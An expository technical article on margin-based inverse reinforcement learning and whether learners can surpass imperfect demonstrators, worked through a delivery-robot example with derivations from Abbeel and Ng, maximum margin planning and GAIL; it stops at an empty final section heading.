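# Margin-based reward inference and learners meant to surpass the demonstrator

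## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations and then do better?

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares a designer from specifying the reward by hand.

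Specifying a reward by hand is often difficult. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than writing down a reward for driving. A driver trades off speed against following distance, prefers some lanes to others and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights they gave these considerations.

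The demonstrator is the person or program that provides the demonstrations. The learner is the system that infers a reward from them and trains a policy on it. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", but many demonstrators perform worse than that word implies. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the examples of robot operators of uneven skill and the fallible human raters who supervise language models. Matching demonstrators like these is a modest achievement, so we would like the learner to surpass them.

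In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that people are often confused about whether imitation systems are meant to outperform the expert, and that designers do not generally intend them to. They add that with inverse reinforcement learning, a learner that has recovered the reward may match or even surpass the expert's performance. A reward can describe a goal that the demonstrator pursues imperfectly. Whether a method can find such a reward depends on what it assumes about the demonstrator.

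### States, policies and feature expectations

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and a transition rule fixes the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

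Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward r that arrives t steps from now adds γᵗr to the total, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total, where the expectation is over starting states and any randomness that follows.

Abbeel and Ng add an assumption that makes the inverse problem manageable. They suppose that a list of measurable features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, captures everything that matters about a state s, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them: R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the list of weights and the dot means "multiply item by item and add up". Because the weights do not change over time, they come outside the expectation:

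V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π. The policy's value under any weights is the dot product of μ(π) and those weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, even if they choose different actions.

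The learner rarely knows the demonstrator's policy, so it estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by summing the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over the trajectories. It can also mix two of its own policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the two policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

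The linear form is less restrictive than it looks. Abbeel and Ng note that a weighted sum can express any reward function if every state-action pair has its own feature. This requires inferring many more weights.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, and its work is described by two features, speed and care. It earns speed points for parcels that arrive quickly and care points for parcels that arrive intact. A robot that delivers nothing earns neither. The owner values speed and care equally, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The learner doesn't know these weights and observes only a demonstrator whose deliveries average 0.5 on each feature. It can choose among three policies.

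| Behaviour | Speed points | Care points | Value under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Skilled | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The cautious policy behaves quite differently from the demonstrator but has the same value because, to the owner, its extra care exactly makes up for its lost speed. The skilled policy's value is 0.15 higher than the demonstrator's.

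### Copying actions, or inferring a reward

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded action in each state, without inferring a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that its main weakness is compounding error. Small prediction errors carry the learner into states that the demonstrator seldom visited, where the recordings offer little guidance, so the learner makes further errors. Even a perfect copy would do no better than the demonstrator, because it would reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes. In the delivery example, its value would be exactly 0.50.

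Gammelli and colleagues contrast the two approaches using a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it would have no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. A learner that infers a reward could infer that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and then choose such roads anywhere in the city.

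Abbeel and Ng compared inferring a reward with copying actions in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, split into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. Their learner inferred weights for the regions and came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simpler copying methods. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy, so the test could show how quickly a learner catches up but not whether it can surpass the demonstrator.

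Gammelli and colleagues describe most inverse reinforcement learning methods as alternating between two updates. In the reward step, the learner adjusts its inferred reward using the demonstrations and, usually, its own latest behaviour. One common rule is to choose reward weights that make the demonstrator outscore the learner by a margin. In the policy step, the learner uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train its policy to maximise the inferred reward. The new policy then feeds into the next reward step, and the loop continues until it settles.

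The learner can improve on the demonstrator only in the policy step, where it searches beyond the recordings. If the reward step returned the true weights, the learner would choose the skilled policy, worth 0.65, even though nobody had demonstrated it. The inferred weights don't have to be exact. Under weights of (0.3, 0.7), the skilled policy scores 0.63 and the cautious one 0.62, so the learner would still choose the skilled policy.

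According to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), imitation methods typically fail to outperform the demonstrator because most either mimic it directly or look for a reward that makes it appear near optimal.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A method that makes the demonstrator appear near optimal does so largely because it needs a rule for choosing among rewards, and the demonstrated behaviour alone does not supply one.

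If the demonstrator is optimal, its total reward must be at least as high as that of any other policy, which in terms of features means w·μ(demonstrator) ≥ w·μ(π) for every π. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies all of these inequalities, since both sides become zero. Every policy is optimal under this all-zero reward, so it is consistent with any behaviour. A reward that gives the same amount c at every step has the same problem, because every policy's total reward is then c/(1 − γ). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

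Many candidate rewards remain even after the blank ones are ruled out. Suppose a different robot has the same three policies available and always picks the cautious one. Weights of (0, 1), which count only care, explain that choice. So do weights of (0.2, 0.8), under which the cautious policy scores 0.68 and the skilled one 0.62. Any pair of positive weights also explains it if the weight on care is at least 2.5 times the weight on speed. All these candidates fit what the robot has done so far, but they can favor different policies when the options change. If better wheels made possible a policy with 0.9 speed points and 0.7 care points, a learner with weights (0.2, 0.8) would switch to it, while a learner with weights (0, 1) would stay with the cautious policy.

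Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the weights changes no decision, and neither does potential shaping, which assigns a bounded number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does afterwards.

More data of the same kind does not remove the problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Behaviour reveals somewhat more about the reward if the demonstrator chooses at random in a known way, with better actions more likely, because the frequencies of its choices then indicate how much better one action is than another. Even then, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline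 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential of the kind just described.

That improvement came from an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, and some such assumption is unavoidable because behaviour depends on both an agent's aim and how it pursues that aim. An agent that maximises a reward R acts identically to one that minimises −R, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. To infer aims from actions, the learner's designer has to specify how the two are connected.

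Methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations make different assumptions about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward, and how much they can infer from flawed behaviour depends a good deal on the assumption. The traditional approach assumes the demonstrator is optimal, then chooses among the rewards consistent with that assumption. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, and the margin methods grew from this idea. Other methods use a probability model in which good behaviour is only more likely than bad. Kim and colleagues require a stated upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score, and keep every reward compatible with all the bounds. Abbeel and Ng describe their expert as trying to optimise a reward without necessarily succeeding.

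### Better than what?

A learner surpasses the demonstrator if it obtains a higher true reward, the measure of success that its designers judge it by but that it never sees. A high score under the inferred reward does not by itself show that the learner has done better, since every policy is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere.

Arora and Doshi recommend evaluating the demonstrator's and learner's policies under the true reward and taking the size of the difference, which they call the inverse learning error. They compare values because reward functions that look very different can lead to the same behaviour, and policies that differ in only one state can have very different outcomes if the task succeeds or fails in that state. This measure suits an optimal demonstrator, whom no learner can beat. If the demonstrator is flawed, the measure counts a better learner as an error just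 as it does a worse one, so a study of learners that surpass the demonstrator has to keep the sign of the difference, which is +0.15 for the skilled policy and −0.50 for standing still.

Saying that a learner did better than its demonstrator requires a true reward to measure against. In a second experiment, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for about two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. On the collision feature, the nasty demonstrator scored 0.1167 and the learned policy scored 0.1332. The learner was slightly better by the style's stated aim and slightly worse by any ordinary standard of driving, though with only one short recording, the gap may be noise. Abbeel and Ng specified no true reward for these runs.

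Even when the true reward is known, "better than the demonstrator" can refer to three different targets. The easiest to beat is the demonstrator's average, which Abbeel and Ng use in their analysis when they compare the learner's expected value with the expert's. Beating the best demonstration is harder. Suppose the robot's demonstrator made three deliveries, worth 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The skilled policy, at 0.65, beats the average of 0.50 but falls short of the best. This target also depends on the amount of data, because an erratic demonstrator who makes more attempts will eventually produce an unusually good one. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* still uses this target, and reports a learner that outperformed the best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks from simulated robot locomotion and Atari games.

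The remaining target is to beat every demonstration, which differs from beating the best one only when the runs start from different situations. Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.80 on an easy route and 0.20 on a hard one, again averaging 0.50. A learner that scores 0.85 and 0.25 beats each demonstration on its own route, but its average of 0.55 is well below the best demonstration's 0.80. A learner that scores 0.75 and 0.55 has a higher average, 0.65, but loses to the demonstration on the easy route. Some methods are stricter and require the learner to beat each demonstration on every feature, because such a learner scores higher under any nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

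## How does a margin objective assume that the demonstrator is best?

A margin objective requires the demonstrator to score higher than the alternatives under the inferred reward. How much this assumes depends on which alternatives are included. Ng and Russell (2000) compare the demonstrator's action in every state with every alternative action. Abbeel and Ng (2004) compare the demonstrator only with policies that the learner has already tried. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) compares the demonstrator with every possible policy but allows exceptions, with a penalty.

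### Optimal in every state

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with the easiest case, where the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state. They work out which rewards make that policy optimal. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the demonstrator's action in every state, and Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a. Let R be the list of rewards, and V the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy.

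Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from Bellman optimality, the rule that an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The immediate reward here is the same for every action, so it drops out and only the destinations matter:

P₁V ≥ PₐV for every action a, in every state

The values depend in turn on the reward. Since V = R + γP₁V, it follows that V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives

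(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action. The all-zero reward satisfies them, so Ng and Russell add a rule for choosing among the rewards that pass. They maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ‖R‖₁, with |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The minimum runs over the actions the demonstrator did not take, so it selects the next-best action in each state. The sum is the total gap between the demonstrator's choices and these next-best actions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that without the limit R_max the reward has no bound, because doubling R doubles every gap. The last term, a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. A standard linear programming solver can find the answer.

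Suppose a robot is either in a corridor or at a parcel desk, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place. The demonstrator always goes to the desk and stays there. The inequalities then reduce to R(desk) ≥ R(corridor), whatever the discount factor, and the gap in both states is R(desk) − R(corridor). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and λ is below 2, the solution is +1 for the desk and −1 for the corridor. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the solution is zero reward for both.

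Now suppose the owner wants the robot at the desk, but the demonstrator dawdles in the corridor out of habit. The same calculation gives +1 for the corridor, and a learner trained on that reward will dawdle too. Ng and Russell's constraints require the demonstrator's behavior to be optimal under the inferred reward, so the method counts even a mistake as something the demonstrator wants.

With many states, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, and there may be no useful weights that make the demonstrator optimal. For this case, the Brown University slides describe a softer objective that penalises violations of the demonstrator's optimality instead of forbidding them. To avoid the all-zero reward, the more recent *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* also maximises a gap, but between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as choosing actions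 uniformly at random. Most flawed demonstrators would do better than that policy, but the method chooses only among rewards that already fit the expert's data.

### Better than every policy found so far

Abbeel and Ng work with feature expectations instead of individual states. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations (E for "expert") and μᵢ for those of the learner's i-th policy. The reward step chooses weights w and a margin t:

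maximise t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μᵢ + t for every policy i found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Here ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Limiting the length serves the same purpose as R_max but makes the problem a quadratic programme instead of a linear one.

The learner keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. The reward step finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most a tolerance ε, the run ends. Otherwise, the policy step adds an optimal policy for those weights to the list, and the reward step runs again.

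Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng note that the reward step is then the same problem that a support vector machine solves, which is to separate two classes of points by the widest possible gap. Here one class contains only the demonstrator and the other contains all the learner's policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward step as training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator from every policy tried so far, and the policy step as looking for a policy that the classifier labels as the demonstrator. Later adversarial imitation methods used a neural network as the classifier.

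The widest margin also equals the distance from the demonstrator's point to the nearest mixture of the learner's policies. As the margin shrinks, some mixture gets closer to matching the demonstrator on every feature.

In Abbeel and Ng's method, each reward step needs only a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on a finite list, so the demonstrator does not have to be optimal. But each round adds the best available policy under the latest reward to the list, which moves the requirement closer to optimality. The learner stops when no reward meets the requirement.

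### The delivery robot under Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

In the delivery example, the demonstrator earns (0.5, 0.5) in speed and care points, the skilled policy earns (0.7, 0.6), and the cautious policy earns (0.2, 0.8). Suppose the learner starts by standing still, which earns (0, 0). Each row below shows one reward step, the resulting scores, and the policy chosen in the policy step that follows.

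| Weights (speed, care) | Margin | Demonstrator | Stand still | Skilled | Cautious | Policy step picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.707 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.71 | Skilled |
| (−0.65, 0.76) | 0.054 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | Cautious |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, the run ends |

The opening reward gives speed and care equal weight, as the owner does, so after one round the learner has the true reward (up to scale) and the best policy. The next reward step rejects that reward because the demonstrator is supposed to score highest, and under it the skilled policy scores 0.92 to the demonstrator's 0.71. The skilled policy is better on both features, so the demonstrator can only outscore it if at least one weight is negative. Penalising speed gives the widest margin. Under the new weights, standing still and the skilled policy both score zero, the demonstrator scores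 0.054, and the cautious policy scores far more than any of them.

Once the cautious policy is on the list, no margin is left. The three policies form a triangle and the demonstrator's point lies inside it, so for any nonzero weights at least one corner of the triangle outscores the demonstrator. A mixture of the three reproduces the demonstrator exactly if the robot follows the skilled policy with probability 15/22, the cautious one with probability 5/44, and stands still with probability 9/44:

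speed: 15/22 × 0.7 + 5/44 × 0.2 = 0.5

care: 15/22 × 0.6 + 5/44 × 0.8 = 0.5

Under the owner's weights, this mixture is worth exactly 0.50, the same as the demonstrator's average. The learner had a policy worth 0.65, but the mixture does nothing on about one run in five, which lowers its average.

Requiring the demonstrator to be optimal, as Ng and Russell do, fails even sooner on this example. With weights a on speed and b on care, the demonstrator scores at least as much as standing still only if a + b ≥ 0, at least as much as the skilled policy only if 2a + b ≤ 0, and at least as much as the cautious policy only if a ≥ b. The first two conditions together force a ≤ 0. The third then gives b ≤ a ≤ 0, and since a + b ≥ 0, both weights must be zero. The all-zero reward is therefore the only one that makes this demonstrator optimal, and it leaves no gaps to maximise.

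Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic programming solver. It keeps one mixture and uses the vector from that mixture to the demonstrator as the weights. After each policy step, it moves the mixture along the line towards the new policy, to the point closest to the demonstrator. On the delivery robot, this version finds the skilled and then the cautious policy, as before. Its mixture is then 0.0037 away from the demonstrator and has a value of 0.497, and further rounds close the gap. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, the projection version converged slightly faster than the other version.

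Mixing is optional. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer can instead test the policies on the final list and keep one that performs acceptably. For any true weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the demonstrator, and it may score well above. An owner who tried all three delivery policies would keep the skilled one. Abbeel and Ng chose their driving policies by inspection, after 30 rounds for each style, and in the grid experiment they reported the best policy on the list. Both choices used information about what counts as good that the demonstrations did not contain.

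### A guarantee that is also a ceiling

Without anyone to make that selection, the learner returns the mixture closest to the demonstrator, whose feature expectations lie within ε of μ_E. Let w\* be the true weights, which Abbeel and Ng scale so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Then

|V(learner) − V(demonstrator)| = |w\*·(μ(learner) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖₂ ‖μ(learner) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng's main theorem guarantees only that the learner will not fall more than ε below the demonstrator, but their proof bounds the difference in both directions. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the theorem with the absolute value of the difference and conclude that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert "but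 also almost as badly".

The guarantee limits how far the learner can surpass the demonstrator because it holds for all weights of the permitted size, and if w is permitted then so is −w. A learner that beat the demonstrator by more than ε under w would lose by the same amount under −w, which would violate the guarantee. For example, switching from the demonstrator's behaviour to the skilled policy gains 0.15 if the owner values speed and care equally, and loses 0.15 if the owner dislikes them equally. Abbeel and Ng's setup does not exclude the second owner, so a learner that must meet the guarantee for both has to give up the gain. Syed and Schapire addressed this by excluding negative weights.

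The ceiling doesn't hold the learner back when the demonstrator is optimal, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment. But if the demonstrator is far below the optimum, the same theorem guarantees that the learner will be too.

The theorem also says how many demonstrations are enough. With k features and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With two features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 on values that can reach 10, the formula requires about 1,750 demonstrations for 95% confidence. For the 64-feature grid, where γ was 0.99, it requires roughly 100,000 for a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value. In practice, a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the demonstrator, so the formula is very conservative. One advantage is that it does not include the number of states.

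### Nearly optimal, with violations at a price

Ratliff and colleagues worked on outdoor robots that plan their own routes. A planner takes a map with a cost for entering each cell and finds the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually tune those costs by hand, but Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn them from example paths. The examples could come from several maps with different starting points and goals, and the learned costs were meant to work on maps the robot had never seen.

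For the i-th example, let yᵢ be the demonstrated path, fᵢ(y) the feature totals along any path y, and Lᵢ(y) a measure of how much y differs from the demonstration. They minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ^q

subject, for every example, to

w·fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)]

The function L is the loss, and a natural choice is the number of cells a path visits that the demonstrator did not. The required margin grows with the loss, so the demonstration must outscore a path with one new cell by 1 and a path with forty by 40. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of its required margin, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. The factors βᵢ adjust for examples of different lengths, and q is 1 or 2, so the penalty applies either to the slack or to its square.

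At the optimum, each slack is as small as its constraint allows, so the shortfall can replace it. The objective is then to minimise a function of w alone, the average weighted shortfall plus a penalty on the length of w. Each update runs the planner with the loss added to the reward as a bonus for departing from the demonstrated path. It then moves w towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path. If the planner still returns the demonstrated path, the margin constraint is met.

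According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, the central premise of this line of work is that the demonstrated policy is near-optimal for some unknown reward. Slack allows the policy to be near-optimal rather than exactly optimal. If one example in a hundred takes an odd detour, the learner incurs a penalty for that violation and fits the other ninety-nine. The theory of *Maximum Margin Planning* is stricter. Its main guarantee for problems that arrive one at a time is that total loss grows more slowly than the number of problems, but this holds only if a single set of weights satisfies every constraint without slack.

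In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a single path drawn on a satellite image. When the path followed a road, the resulting planner followed roads in a different region, and when it ran through woodland, the planner kept to the trees. These results show that the learned costs carry over to new terrain. But the stated aim was to copy the demonstrator, and any departure from the demonstrated path counted as loss, so the results cannot show whether the planner found better routes than the demonstrator did.

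Feature matching makes the learner as good as the demonstrator under every reward linear in the features, so the learner is near-optimal under a given reward only if the demonstrator is. The delivery mixture matches its demonstrator perfectly and is still 0.15 short of the best policy under the owner's weights. Ratliff and colleagues overstated what matching achieves when they considered it too strong an assumption because it would make a learner near-optimal for every such reward at once.

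### When the weights collapse to zero

Maximum margin planning can always set the weights to zero. All paths then have the same score, and each example's shortfall is the largest loss any path could incur. Nonzero weights improve the objective only if they reduce the average shortfall, which they may not do when the demonstrations are noisy.

Suppose three routes A, B and C connect the same two places. Each has its own feature, and the loss for taking a different route from the demonstrator is always 1. Route A is the best, but the demonstrator is erratic and takes A on 40% of trips and B and C on 30% each. With zero weights, every trip has a shortfall of 1. If the learner raises the weight on A by x, for x up to 1, the shortfall falls to 1 − x on the A trips but rises to 1 + x on all the others. The average is

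0.4(1 − x) + 0.6(1 + x) = 1 + 0.2x

which is worse than leaving the weights at zero. No other change to the three weights helps either, and squaring the shortfalls gives the same answer. More data doesn't help as long as the proportions stay the same. If the demonstrator took A on 60% of trips, the average would be 1 − 0.2x, and the learner would correctly come to favour A. In this example the best route has to account for more than half the trips before the margin can detect it, even though A is already the most common choice at 40%.

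Statisticians call this weakness a lack of Fisher consistency. A method is Fisher consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it reaches the right answer for its own target. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* claims this property for its own objective and contrasts that objective with earlier margin-based imitation, citing Ratliff and colleagues.

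The same collapse can occur in the delivery robot example when the demonstrator's average is the only demonstration and the loss is 1 for each of the three policies. A mixture of those policies has the same features as the demonstrator, so the policies' leads over the demonstrator, weighted by their shares of the mixture, always add up to zero. Unless every lead is zero, at least one policy is ahead and the shortfall is greater than 1, its value at zero weights. The minimum is therefore at zero weights, even with no penalty on their length.

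The collapse in this example depends on the losses being equal. If the loss is instead the total difference in speed and care points, it is 1.0 for standing still, 0.6 for cautious and 0.3 for skilled. With a small enough length penalty, the best weights are then about (0.73, 0.32). Under these weights the skilled policy scores 0.70 and the demonstrator 0.52, so the learner picks the skilled policy and surpasses the demonstrator, with an unavoidable margin violation. This favorable result is an accident of the loss function. If the loss is 1 for the skilled policy and 0.3 for each of the others, the weight on speed turns negative, and standing still and cautious tie for best. When no nonzero weights can make the demonstrator best, the inferred reward depends heavily on the designer's choice of loss.

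Bagnell, who co-developed maximum margin planning, soon helped replace the margin with a probability model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the model for records of real driving, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect. It can handle a demonstrator who splits trips 40/30/30 among three routes by giving the routes those probabilities. But the method still fits the demonstrator's average features, so Abbeel and Ng's ceiling also applies whenever the true reward is linear in those features.

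*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) still uses a margin, applying it to language models fine-tuned to produce less toxic text. For each prompt, it pairs an output from the fine-tuned model with one from the original model and labels the fine-tuned output as better. If Δ is the inferred reward of the fine-tuned output minus that of the original output, the loss for the pair is max(0, M − Δ), which is zero once Δ reaches the margin M. The objective treats the fine-tuned model as the demonstrator and assumes that its output is better on every prompt.

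Slack in maximum margin planning allows the margin to go unmet on a hard example. Patel and colleagues instead demand a larger margin, at least early in training, on pairs where the lead is small or negative, which they call failures. They prove that these extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but a mistaken constraint would shrink it too. If the fine-tuned output was the more toxic of a pair, training would put the most weight on a pair whose label is wrong. They reduce the weight on failures as training goes on, to avoid fitting noise, and where toxicity labels exist, they also use those to identify failures.

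## Does a margin objective really keep the learner at or below the demonstrator?

A margin method can find a policy that outperforms the demonstrator, even though its objective looks for rewards under which the demonstrator outperforms the learner. Arbital's essay on Abbeel and Ng's method says that their framework "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert". This is true, up to the tolerance ε, of the mixture that their algorithm converges to. But before converging, the algorithm found the skilled delivery policy, which is worth 0.65 to the owner, compared with 0.50 for the demonstrator's policy.

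### What each step does to the learner's score

Margin methods solve some version of

max over f in F, min over π: J(demonstrator, f) − J(π, f)

where F is the set of allowed rewards and J(π, f) is the expected total of reward f when an agent follows π. The reward step changes f to widen the demonstrator's lead. The policy step changes π to shrink that lead or reverse it.

The reward step changes inferred scores without changing anyone's behaviour. In the delivery example, the second reward step cut the skilled policy's inferred score from 0.92 to 0, but the policy was still worth just as much to the owner. The policy step changes the learner's behaviour to raise its score under the current reward. If this step finds the best available policy, and the demonstrator's behaviour is among those available, the learner ends the step with a score at least as high as the demonstrator's.

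Who leads under the inferred reward therefore depends on which step ran last, and it does not settle who leads under the true one. The limit on the true reward comes from convergence. Let gap(π) be the largest lead that the demonstrator can have over π under any reward in F. If F contains both the true reward r and its negative, −r, the argument behind Abbeel and Ng's ceiling carries over:

J(π, r) − J(demonstrator, r) = J(demonstrator, −r) − J(π, −r) ≤ gap(π)

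So the learner's true lead cannot exceed its remaining gap. The skilled policy, for example, leads by 0.15 under the owner's weights and has a gap of 0.22 over all weights of length at most 1. If training drives the gap to zero, the lead must disappear too. A learner can finish ahead if training stops before the gap reaches zero, or if F does not contain the negative of the true reward. It can also finish ahead by luck, if the recorded demonstrations it matches are better than the demonstrator's long-run average.

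An open gap can also leave the learner far behind. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The reward step may then reward stars because they distinguish the human's play from the learner's. In the policy step, the learner trains to reach stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing normally. Here the pressure on the inferred reward does lower the true score.

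### The same game in adversarial imitation

Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes imitation as a two-player zero-sum game between a learner and a discriminator, a function that detects differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. These differences can be measured in many ways, and it is hard to choose one without prior knowledge of the task. Swamy therefore proposes minimising the largest difference under any of them, which leads to the same kind of objective as above. The stated goal is to match the expert's performance.

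The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that the pair came from the learner. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

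Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and λ sets its weight. In each round the learner runs its policy, updates the network to distinguish its own state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and then takes a small policy step with −log D as its reward. A pair gets a reward of about 0.1 if the network assigns a 90% probability that it is the learner's, and about 2.3 if that probability is 10%.

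Ho and Ermon analyse this through the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It is the same as the feature expectations when every state-action pair has its own feature. They prove that if the reward may be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its form, inferring a reward and optimising it reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so the learner copies the demonstrator's policy, including its mistakes. This extends Abbeel and Ng's ceiling from rewards linear in the chosen features to every reward that depends on state and action.

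Exact matching is impractical with limited data because the learner could never enter a situation missing from the recordings, so GAIL penalises the difference smoothly. With the best possible discriminator D, the first two terms of its objective equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL in these terms. At an exact match, the best D is 1/2 everywhere, so every state–action pair gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69. The inferred reward is then constant and contains no information about the task.

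### The demonstrator only has to outscore the learner

Ho and Ermon describe inverse reinforcement learning as finding a cost function under which the expert is uniquely optimal. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the game requires less. As in Abbeel and Ng's reward step, the demonstrator only has to outscore the learner's policies so far. In the delivery example, under each of the two nonzero rewards, a policy the learner had not yet tried beat the demonstrator.

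Ren and colleagues use the point to save computation. If a proposed reward sits at a single end point of a branching tree of decisions, the learner may have to search the whole tree to find it, and the next reward may sit somewhere else. They drop the requirement to find the best policy each time. Over a sequence of rewards f₁, ..., f_T, the learner's policies only have to keep up with the demonstrator on average:

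Σₜ [J(demonstrator, fₜ) − J(πₜ, fₜ)] ≤ Reg(T)

Reg(T) is the total shortfall allowed over T rounds. If the reward step also follows a rule whose average error shrinks towards zero, the mixture of the learner's policies falls short of the demonstrator's true reward by at most Reg(T)/T plus a vanishing term. Ren and colleagues state this bound only as a limit on the shortfall, but they assume that the negative of every allowed reward is also allowed, and their proof covers the worst allowed reward, so the same quantity also limits how far the mixture can exceed the demonstrator's true reward.

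Their argument removes the assumption that the demonstrator is best under the inferred reward, but it does not make the learner more likely to surpass the demonstrator, and may make it less likely to. Under the opening delivery reward, a full policy step must return the skilled policy. A step that only has to do at least as well as the demonstrator could return the cautious policy, which ties with the demonstrator at 0.71, or a copy of the demonstrator. Ren and colleagues also mix the demonstrator's data into the policy step to keep the search near demonstrated behaviour. Their experiments were about reaching the demonstrator's performance faster. On simulated walking and running robots, with random actions injected to make the tasks harder, their learners reached that level with less practice than earlier methods needed.

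### Language models trained against human answers

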